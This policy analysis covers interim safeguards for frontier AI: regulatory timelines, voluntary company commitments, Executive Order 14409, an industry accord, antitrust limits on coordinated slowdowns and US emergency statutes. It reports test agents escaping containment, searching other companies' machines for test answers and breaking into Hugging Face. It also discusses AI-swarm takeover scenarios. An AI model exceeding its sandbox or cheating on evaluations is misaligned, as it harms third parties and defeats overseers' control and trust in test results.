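# Interim safeguards for advanced AI and how they become national and international law

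## What interim safeguards are and why governments use them

An interim safeguard is a measure that a government or company adopts quickly to limit a risk until a lasting rule replaces it. In AI policy, the risk comes from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the companies that build them. A company might promise to let government scientists test a model before release, an agency might issue an emergency regulation, or several developers might agree to limit how fast they advance capabilities. Such measures can take effect within days or weeks because they skip a vote in a legislature, public comment, or ratification by other states, but most of those steps help give a law its legitimacy and make it last.

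A statute is a law that a legislature passes, and it stays in force until the legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down. A regulation is a rule that an agency writes to carry out a statute, and it also has the force of law. An executive order is a US president's written direction to federal agencies, and a later president can revoke it. A treaty binds the states that consent to it, usually by signing it and then ratifying it at home. Soft law means commitments, codes and frameworks that no court can enforce as such. Bullock (2026), a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, uses the term for tools such as voluntary standards. Codification means turning a temporary, informal or executive measure into a statute or a binding international agreement.

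### The timing problem

The research group Epoch AI keeps a table of model release dates. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, GPT-5.1 on 13 November, GPT-5.2 on 11 December, GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026 and GPT-5.5 on 23 April, at intervals of four to fourteen weeks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 and four more flagship models by 9 June 2026, the last two of them twelve days apart. Version numbers are a poor measure of progress, but Epoch also combines many test results into a single capabilities index. The Decoder reported in mid-2026 that the lead on this index had changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median leader had stayed on top for about seven weeks. The jumps between leaders have become smaller and more frequent.

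An ordinary US regulation appears to take years, though data on the whole process are thin and none of the samples is good. The agency publishes a proposal, takes public comment and then publishes a final text. The rule then generally waits at least another 30 days before it takes effect, or 60 if it is a major one, according to *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) traced 16 significant rules and found an average of about four years, with a range from about one year to nearly fourteen. The sample is now old, and GAO warned that it did not represent all agencies or all rules. GAO's *Aviation Rulemaking*, which covered 76 significant aviation rules from the late 1990s, found a median of two and a half years from formal start to publication. That figure excludes the time before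 the aviation agency began work, which was at least five years for a quarter of the rules that Congress had ordered. *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights*, from the advocacy group Public Citizen, found an average of 4.4 years for economically significant rules with an extra early round of comment, and half that for those without one.

A US bill has no timetable, and most bills never become law. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei estimates that Congress can take "several years" to act. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive and wants legislation, so his figure is an interested party's impression. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) counts only 27 bills that became law in 2023. However, Congress passed its main pandemic relief law in March 2020, within weeks of the first lockdowns, so the delay depends partly on political will.

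Treaties vary even more in how long they take. Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, points to the Kigali Amendment, which added a class of refrigerant gases to the treaty that protects the ozone layer. A full draft was ready for years before governments agreed on it. They adopted it in October 2016, but it did not enter into force until January 2019, even though it amended a treaty that already worked.

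The table below assumes every process started on the day OpenAI released GPT-5. The last column also assumes the leading model keeps changing every seven weeks.

| Process | Time taken | Finish, if begun on 7 August 2025 | Changes of leading model by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest rule in the 2009 GAO sample | about 1 year | August 2026 | 7 |
| Kigali Amendment, from adoption to entry into force | 2 years 2½ months | October 2027 | 16 |
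| Median aviation rule, from formal start | 2½ years | February 2028 | 19 |
| US statute, reading "several years" as three | 3 years | August 2028 | 22 |
| Average rule in the 2009 GAO sample | about 4 years | August 2029 | 30 |

When a US agency finds good cause, such as an emergency, it can issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency collects public comments. The agency still needs a statute that gives it power over the subject.

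### What made the question urgent in 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for a change of mind about slowing down: an attack by OpenAI's agents on another company and AI's growing role in building AI.

The attack grew out of a test in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well several models could break into software. OpenAI ran the models with fewer safeguards than its public products have, but meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got out anyway, turned an internal server into a message board, and searched other companies' machines for the test's answers. They broke into a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal and then into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of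 the tasks the agents discussed came from that group. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that METR, a research institute that investigated independently, counted roughly 700 agents in the attack over six days, and about 1,200 that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

The dates matter more to a regulator than the technique does. An agent left the first message on 12 May, during a training run. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp its significance. The alarm that led to the discovery came on 19 July, and OpenAI disclosed its involvement two days later. So the behaviour went on for almost ten weeks inside one of the best-resourced AI companies before its leaders understood it, and nobody outside the company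 could have known about it.

The attack injured no one and did little economic damage, as Amodei concedes. But he worries that within six to twelve months, a more skilled swarm with the same faults might take over much of the internet through a network of hijacked computers. This is a forecast by the head of a rival company, but OpenAI also treated the incident as serious. It called the episode a "warning shot" and wrote that keeping safeguards ahead of risk would include "pacing capabilities when needed". According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI paused its model training, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that developers may have to pace AI so that society has time to harden its defences.

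The other reason is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build the next ones. Winter and Bullock note that by April, engineers at some frontier companies had already reported that current models wrote a significant majority of the code for their successors. Amodei dates a drastic acceleration to roughly the summer of 2026. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Their statement, reprinted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that the companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research". If they are right, the seven-week figure describes a period of slower progress than the one to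 come.

### What there is to stabilise

People who talk of stabilising frontier AI have different aims, and a measure that serves one of them may do nothing for another.

One aim is to stop the release of a particular dangerous model. In June Amodei proposed mandatory outside testing for models above a threshold of computing power, in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block a model that failed, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft. Winter and Bullock judge that existing law would probably have allowed a company to release, without warning, a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. But a power to block releases would not have stopped the July attack, because the model behind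 most of it was an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

Slowing development also affects those internal models. Under this approach, which advocates call pacing, developers keep training models, but slowly enough to leave time for safety work and for outsiders to check it. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In the same essay, he dismisses the 2023 calls for a pause, arguing that researchers could have done little with the extra time because the models were too weak to teach them much about the dangers.

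The least demanding aim of interim safeguards is to keep options open while evidence comes in. A government can collect information, hire people who understand it, and prepare powers in advance. Chatham House recommends emergency powers that take effect automatically under defined conditions and allow temporary restrictions on operations, among other measures. Courts and public scrutiny would check their use. Such preparation stops nothing by itself, so its value depends on whether someone acts in time.

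### The case against acting early

Regulators face the Collingridge dilemma: a technology's effects are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. Opponents of early rules emphasize the difficulty of foresight, and past cases support them. Congress tried to anticipate home taping with the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, but the personal computer made most of the act obsolete almost at once. By contrast, Winter and Bullock argue that the hands-off US approach to the early internet looks good in hindsight.

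One example from AI is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek built a leading reasoning model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, so it somewhat overstates how far the model fell below the threshold, but the bill would clearly have missed a model it should have covered. California would have needed another bill to change the threshold, which would have taken many more months.

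Mistaken rules also tend to stay in place. Companies and agencies organise themselves around them, and repealing a statute is slow for the same reasons that passing one is. Meanwhile people go without the technology's benefits. Winter and Bullock suggest that barriers to nuclear power have likely caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution. Amodei favours slowing down but also feels the harm of delay, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If only democracies hold back, research continues in authoritarian states and the overall danger may not fall.

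The usual argument for temporary measures is that they can be corrected. The record of interim final rules offers some evidence for this. GAO reviewed 116 major interim final rules from 2013 to early 2025 and found that agencies had asked for comments on 99% of them. Its 2012 review found that agencies frequently amended or finalised such rules in response to comments. Correction works for these rules because the procedure allows for comments and changes after a rule is issued.

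This answers the objection about wrong rules far better than the one about lost benefits. A government can withdraw a bad restriction after a year, but it cannot recover the benefits lost in that year. Calling a measure temporary does not ensure that it ends, so it matters a great deal whether the text sets an expiry date. Governments can also drop an easily reversed measure that was doing no harm. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed that developers of the most advanced models report their safety tests to the government. Winter and Bullock estimate that the burden would have been about five companies each sending an email every few months. The government abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

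### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock respond with a strategy they call radical optionality, in which governments avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on the ability to regulate well later. They start from four premises. AI may change society as much as the industrial revolution did, and within ten years. Nobody knows what form the change will take. AI's military uses make some government oversight inevitable. And a competent regulator takes years to build, so a government that waits for proof before starting won't have one ready when the proof arrives.

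They therefore propose measures that cost taxpayers money but cost developers little: reporting duties, audits, protection for whistleblowers, better security at the companies, government testing of models, and salaries that can attract experts. They prefer rules that take effect only when a stated condition is met, and definitions that an agency can update without a new statute. They argue from expected value that even if a measure has a 95% chance of being useless, a 5% chance of improving the outcome of so large a transition would justify the cost many times over.

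A government given new powers over AI may use them where they aren't needed. Winter and Bullock reply that elected bodies must oversee the regulators, and that reporting duties and testing offices are harder to abuse than powers of command. Because they take the danger seriously, they do not ask for wider emergency powers. They cite the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, in which, in their view, the government used powers meant for emergencies and foreign adversaries against a domestic company over a contract. This leaves a gap in their strategy, because a government with only days to act would turn to emergency powers, and an agency without authority could not intervene, however well informed it was.

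The strategy also does not specify when to move from preparation to action. It accepts that a substantive response could become necessary once "dire risks to public safety are manifesting", but it was written in April 2026, three months before the Hugging Face attack. Amodei had supported much the same light measures but decided by June that they were no longer enough. The two positions share most of their reasoning but differ on when to act.

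### Four routes

A government that decides to act has four options, and often uses several. It can reach a voluntary agreement with companies, as in the White House Accord. This is quick but depends on the companies' continued goodwill. It can take executive action by issuing orders and regulations, but only within the limits of existing statutes. It can seek a new statute, which is slow to pass and hard to repeal. Or it can negotiate with other states, which is the only way to bind developers beyond the reach of its own law.

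Measures can move from one route to another. Frontier companies were already publishing safety policies voluntarily when California and New York passed laws requiring them to publish similar documents. The documents changed little, but companies can no longer choose to stop publishing them.

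## Voluntary agreements between governments and AI companies

When no law applies, a government can still ask AI companies for voluntary commitments. The companies promise certain conduct, usually in public and under their executives' names, and the government gives something in return. It may share classified knowledge about hacking, help a company find early customers, or lend the prestige of a White House ceremony. Companies also face an unspoken threat that if they refuse, they may end up with a statute they like less.

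Voluntary agreements are usually weakest on checking, because each company reports on itself unless the agreement provides for an outside tester. The promises are soft law, and in most cases the only penalty for breaking one is bad publicity, but other laws apply to some broken promises. The Federal Trade Commission can act against statements that deceive consumers, as it has long done with false privacy promises. Investors can sue a listed company that misled them, and this now applies to Anthropic, whose shares began trading in November 2026. Both kinds of action work better against a false statement of fact than against a vague plan, so a company that writes "we test every model before release" takes on more legal risk than one that writes "we will work towards testing".

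### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

On 21 July 2023 the Biden White House announced eight commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Among other things, the companies promised to test models before release with outside help, to publish what each model could and couldn't do, and to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which let anyone who steals them run a copy). Nine more companies joined over the following year. Most of the promises applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. The promises had no deadlines, and nobody had the job of checking that the companies kept them. The companies intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. More than three years later, Congress has not passed such a law.

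*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) provides the best evidence on whether the companies kept their commitments. It scores all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half, and the average for the security of model weights was 17%. That last figure may understate how secure the weights are, because a company with excellent security that it never describes would score badly. Still, a commitment that outsiders cannot verify is of little value to them.

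The next commitments were more specific. The British and South Korean governments obtained them from 16 companies, including Zhipu AI of China, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would define the level at which the company considered risks intolerable, and the company would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The deadline made it possible to see which companies had failed to comply. METR, the research institute that later investigated the Hugging Face attack, counted 12 companies with published policies in March 2025, when about 20 had signed the commitments.

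The Seoul commitments gave nobody the authority to decide whether a company had broken them, so a dispute over Google's compliance ended without a ruling. Google launched its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published a safety report on it only weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company in an open letter of breaking the commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them.

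### Executive Order 14409

In 2024, the AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major models before and after release. President Trump came into office promising less oversight of AI, and his administration turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The government therefore already had a voluntary testing arrangement when Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The Federation of American Scientists, in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026), says the order created the first federal review framework for frontier models.

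According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, Trump was due to sign a more ambitious draft of the order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. He later signed the reduced version in private.

Much of the order concerns the defence of government computers. Section 3 deals with new models, and the text in the Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a process that works roughly as follows:

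1. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The NSA's director then decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building meets that standard.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "trusted partners", meaning outside organisations that get to use it early.
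4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of helping operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies, to fix weaknesses before attackers find them.

The wording gives developers a lot of discretion. Thirty days is the maximum, so a company that hands over its model one day ahead has still taken part. The period ends when trusted partners get the model, which may be before the public does. The order gives officials no power to delay a release if the tests go badly. Models qualify only on cyber capability, so the scheme would exclude one that could help someone build a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. Because access is tied to a planned release, the scheme also excludes purely internal models, such as the one behind most of July's attack on Hugging Face.

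The order's licensing clause, often described as a ban, provides only that nothing in Section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. An agency therefore can't use the order as its authority for a compulsory licence, but the clause does not bind Congress, and agencies keep any powers they hold under other statutes. The clause's political effect was broader, because it showed companies in June that this president did not intend to make testing a condition of release.

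CAISI has a smaller role than its history would suggest. The order does not name it. The NSA makes the decision, and the Commerce Department consults through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI. The centre's standing then became less clear. *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS News, described recent requests for officials at the centre, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to report informally to a White House office. The centre's value to a voluntary scheme depends on companies trusting it with their secrets and the public trusting its findings, and it could lose the trust of both if it answers to political staff.

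A second paper from the Federation of American Scientists, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider with the right expertise can catch a mistake. There are also no public criteria for choosing trusted partners, although early access to a leading model may be worth a lot to a company. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, which already hold clearances and don't depend on AI developers for money, assess the evaluations, and that NIST publish criteria for partners. Adding an assessor would make the timetable tight, because the whole window is 30 days at most.

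Some secrecy is justified, because companies could train their models for a published test of hacking ability, and adversaries could learn from it what to look for. But the administration kept the framework itself secret as well as the tests. It met its deadline of 1 August, and CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) that it had called a meeting with industry for the following Tuesday. Officials would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. Outsiders therefore had no text they could use to judge whether a company was taking part, and no official figures on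 how many models the government had tested or what it found.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

By September, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed cases in which their models reached systems they should not have. On 29 September, Trump and six company leaders signed a short agreement in response. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the six as the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and the same day he ordered federal agencies to adopt it. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed in 2023, were not among the six. The text is available from the American Presidency Project, an archive at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

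Companies that train and deploy frontier models agree to set up four layers of control:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use. This covers cyber, biological and chemical threats, and the company also ensures that its models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal checking team.** Its staff confirm that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
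3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** This person or firm independently assesses the same controls.
4. **An independent committee of the board.** Its directors receive reports from everyone above and ensure that the company deals with what they find.

Banks and other large companies have long organised their risk management in much the same way. The Accord improves on Executive Order 14409 in one important respect, because its controls apply during training and so cover models that a company never releases. But the auditor assesses only whether controls "are operating as intended", in the wording quoted by the Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). A company could therefore pass with weak controls, as long as they work as intended.

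The layers also depend on managers who act on warnings. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that heard directly from the checking team might have learned of those warnings, but it would still have had to overrule the executives while the company was racing its competitors.

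The agreement set no deadlines or sanctions. Trump called it "morally binding", and when reporters asked about enforcement, he replied, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Rivals have a motive to expose one another's failures, but they can't observe one another's training runs, where the trouble in May began.

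Two months later, on 3 December, the heads of the administration's AI task force and company leaders agreed to set official dates for four of the Accord's central goals, according to a Semafor report excerpted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Companies are to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. A voluntary agreement can therefore become stricter fairly quickly without a law, although a company that misses a date still faces no legal penalty.

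The Accord acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into "laws or regulations", but the companies commit to them either way. Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start". Sacks presented it as companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

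### What companies did alone

OpenAI paused some of its own work twice. Axios reported in August 2026 that the company was pausing some reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks. On 20 September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and it resumed on 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI described the changes that followed: frontier training now runs without live internet access, a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and staff must review a model before it moves from research to wider internal use and again before release. A pause of eleven days does little by itself, but this one gave OpenAI time to make lasting repairs to its containment.

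Anthropic had already committed, in Amodei's September essay, to embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing access much like an employee's. He reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that they have begun work, and he describes the Accord as advocating similar steps across the industry. That reading is generous, because a company could meet the Accord's requirement with an auditor who visits once a year and sees prepared documents, while an embedded evaluator can follow a problem as it develops. An outsider with that access might have pressed OpenAI about the warning signs its staff saw in May, but might also have missed them.

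On 30 November Anthropic went further. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its model weights and improve alignment. No incident prompted the delay, and Amodei said he would extend it if necessary. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. The wait is a small limit on recursive self-improvement, and it applies to a use of models that customers don't see and Executive Order 14409 doesn't cover.

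Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is plausible for Anthropic's own position, but rivals kept working, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities across the field by only a few days.

Anthropic hopes others will copy it. Amodei says this has worked before. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks that person to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he writes, other companies "become much more interested" in the practice. This is plausible because recruits are scarce and valuable, but the evidence is one executive's account of his own company's influence. It should work best for practices that demand little of a company, since few would give up six weeks to win over a handful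 of researchers.

### Why slowing down together raises antitrust questions

A company can slow its AI development alone without breaking competition law, but it may be committing an offence if it agrees with rivals to do so. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. US courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal without weighing their benefits. A joint delay of new models could look like a limit on output, because customers would wait longer for a better product while the companies saved money on training.

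Good intentions are a poor defence in antitrust cases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was good for safety, because Congress had already chosen competition. Informal approval from officials doesn't help much either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Court held that the oil companies had no immunity even if government employees had known of their scheme and tacitly approved it. Trump's signature on the Accord therefore offers little protection by itself. The Accord probably doesn't need much, because courts usually judge joint safety standards by their effects, and none of its four layers limits how fast companies develop AI. The regular meetings it sets up are riskier if companies start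 discussing release dates instead of audits.

Chatbot subscribers filed the first lawsuit before the Accord, suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. They allege that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. On those facts alone the claim looks weak. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have had to present facts that suggest an actual agreement, and similar behaviour by rivals is not enough. But successful antitrust plaintiffs recover three times their losses, and a chatbot company can have hundreds of millions of customers, so even a small chance of losing gives company lawyers a reason to keep their executives from meeting with rivals.

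Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would cover safety talks. Altman thought safety work need not wait for one. Both may be right, since companies can share research on safeguards under existing law, but an agreement on the pace of AI development is much harder to defend without a waiver. The objection to a waiver is that a few dominant companies could use it to hold back smaller rivals, or could start discussing prices and products in their safety talks. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, found that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

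Guidance would solve only part of the problem. The Justice Department can already tell companies whether it intends to challenge a proposed agreement, but that doesn't stop private plaintiffs like the subscribers from suing. A statute could stop them, and so, in most circumstances, could a government order to slow down, because each company would then be obeying the law instead of making a deal with its competitors. This helps to explain why the employees who wrote about pacing in July addressed the US government, and why OpenAI and Anthropic could endorse their letter, according to a headline collected by The AI Daily Brief (2026), a newsletter.

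### Do voluntary agreements replace law or prepare for it?

Critics fear that these agreements take the place of legislation, because a legislator who would otherwise feel pressure to act can point to a signed document. The Federation of American Scientists warns of "a decade of voluntary commitments and no enforceable accountability". The administration's statements give this charge some support, since the president wants companies to police themselves and his order disclaims any authority for licensing. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026) called the order a step in the right direction but added that voluntary frameworks "are not enough".

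Defenders reply that a law needs existing practices to build on, since an agency can't require an audit that nobody knows how to perform. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, points out that the order creates substantial institutions, including the NSA's benchmarks and the review window, even though participation is voluntary. A later Congress could make participation compulsory without having to invent the tests. There are also precedents for turning voluntary measures into binding rules. Within months of the 2023 commitments, the Biden administration issued an executive order that required some developers to report their test results, although Trump later revoked it. State legislatures have since written companies' safety frameworks into law.

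The charge that voluntary agreements replaced legislation is hard to prove, because nobody can observe what Congress would have done without them, and Congress had passed little on AI before 2023 either. The reply that voluntary practices can later become law is better supported, but only for practices that outsiders can see. Legislators in California and New York could copy safety frameworks because companies had published them, but they could learn almost nothing from a testing framework that the White House keeps secret.

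Companies also shape the practices they volunteer for. Amodei's outline for federal legislation consists of risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Anthropic presents its recent measures as first steps towards these. If Congress adopted the outline, it would be asking other companies to do what Anthropic already does. The rules could still be good, and Anthropic's experience could show legislators what a company loses by waiting 14 days. But legislators would also need evidence from someone other than Anthropic. The auditors whom companies must hire by the end of December could provide it if they are free to publish what they find. Under the Accord, their reports go to a committee of each company's own board.

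## Orders and rules the US government can issue under existing law

An executive order can bind private companies, including AI companies, only where Congress has already given the president or an agency power over the subject. President Truman ran into this limit in April 1952, when he seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. A federal judge ruled against him three weeks later, and in early June the Supreme Court agreed, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, that no law allowed the seizure.

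Congress has never passed a law on slowing AI development, so officials have to work with statutes written for other purposes. The Defense Production Act lets the government direct private industry for national defence. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president control dealings with foreigners during an emergency. The Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department decide which goods, software and technology may go abroad. Presidents have used all three on parts of the AI industry since 2022, though never to stop a company from training a model.

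### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950. The president can use most of it without declaring an emergency if he finds that an action promotes the "national defense". Congress has widened the definition of that term several times, and it now includes protecting critical infrastructure. In *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a Biden-era memorandum, the Institute for Law & AI lists the Act first among the existing powers that could help the government oversee frontier AI. The Institute also concludes that a full licensing system would almost certainly need a new law.

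Under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, the government can demand information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The Commerce Department has mostly used this power to survey industries that matter to the military. Title I lets an agency attach a priority rating to a contract, and the company must then fill that order before its unrated ones. During the COVID-19 pandemic the government used ratings to get masks and ventilators made on its schedule, and it could use them to get priority access to cloud computing in a crisis. Title I also lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities", which could include AI chips, but no president has used that power since the end of the Cold War.

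A rated order under the Defense Production Act can bind a company within days. A regulation under the Act normally needs 30 days of public comment, which officials can waive in urgent cases. A company that objects can ask a court to rule that the order goes beyond the Act. Disobeying a Title I order carries at most a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, so a frontier AI company would worry far more about the prison term or a court order to comply than about the fine. Most of these powers expire unless Congress renews them, and the last long renewal ran to September 2025.

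Under Section 708, which is permanent, the president can approve a voluntary agreement among competitors in the interests of national defence. Companies that follow the agreement then have a defence against antitrust suits, including private ones, which could help with the antitrust problem that keeps rivals from agreeing to slow down. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that such an agreement could even set how quickly training runs grow. The narrow waiver that Amodei asked for may therefore already exist. Approval would not be immediate, because the Attorney General must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. In the pandemic, the government's agreement with medical suppliers took effect in August 2020, five months after Trump declared a national emergency.

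### Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, created the first federal duty on frontier AI developers to tell the government what they were building. The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic), or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. No known model had reached the 10^26 threshold at the time. The order also covered anyone who owned a computing cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. Running at full speed, a cluster of that size would perform 10^26 operations in just under twelve days.

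The order used section 705 of the Defense Production Act to require developers to report on their training runs, on who held the model weights and how they protected them, and on the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The Commerce Department said on social media that it had begun to require these reports by 29 January 2024, but it gave no details. In September 2024 it proposed a regulation that would have required developers to report every quarter on training under way or planned for the next six months, and to answer follow-up questions within 30 days.

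Republican politicians and some technology lobbyists questioned whether this was legal. One complaint was that the Act "is about production… not restriction". The Institute for Law & AI's memorandum calls this argument legally dubious, and it seems misdirected, since a duty to report restricts very little. But the use was unusual, because earlier surveys had recorded the state of an industry at one moment, while this one was to continue indefinitely. When Congress renewed the Act in 1992, the first President Bush had warned that peacetime surveys of this kind would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people in business. No company sued, so no judge ruled on the question.

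President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Because Commerce had not finished the regulation, the duty ended with the order, after less than fifteen months. If Commerce had finished it, the administration would have had to repeal it through a formal process or leave it in place and decline to enforce it. The revocation did not alter section 705, so a later president could revive the duty as long as Congress keeps that section in force.

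### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) has a higher threshold. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat". The threat must come wholly or substantially from outside the United States (Congressional Research Service, 2026). He can then block, regulate or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. An order can take effect on the day he signs it, and a wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison. Biden used the Act in August 2023 to restrict US investment in Chinese AI companies, but the detailed rules took effect only in January 2025 because the Treasury took public comments first.

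Courts have stopped presidents from using IEEPA in ways that Congress did not authorise. Congress has barred presidents from using the act to control "informational materials", such as films and publications. In 2020 two federal judges relied on that exception to block Trump's orders against the video app TikTok. The text a chatbot produces might qualify for the same protection.

The Supreme Court set a broader limit on the President's powers under IEEPA in a trade case, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). On 20 February, it held by six votes to three that IEEPA "does not authorize the President to impose tariffs". The Act lets him "regulate" imports, but the majority treated taxation as a separate power that the Constitution gives to Congress, as the law firm Paul, Weiss explains in *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*. Justice Kavanaugh dissented, joined by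 Justices Thomas and Alito, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Supreme Court Vacates IEEPA Tariffs* (2026).

### Export controls and interim final rules

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restrict exports without an emergency. BIS can require a licence to export an item, or to transfer it within a foreign country, when it judges one necessary for national security or foreign policy, and it can refuse to grant that licence. Controlled "technology" includes information, and under the "deemed export" rule, showing that information to a foreign national in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. Criminal violations carry up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

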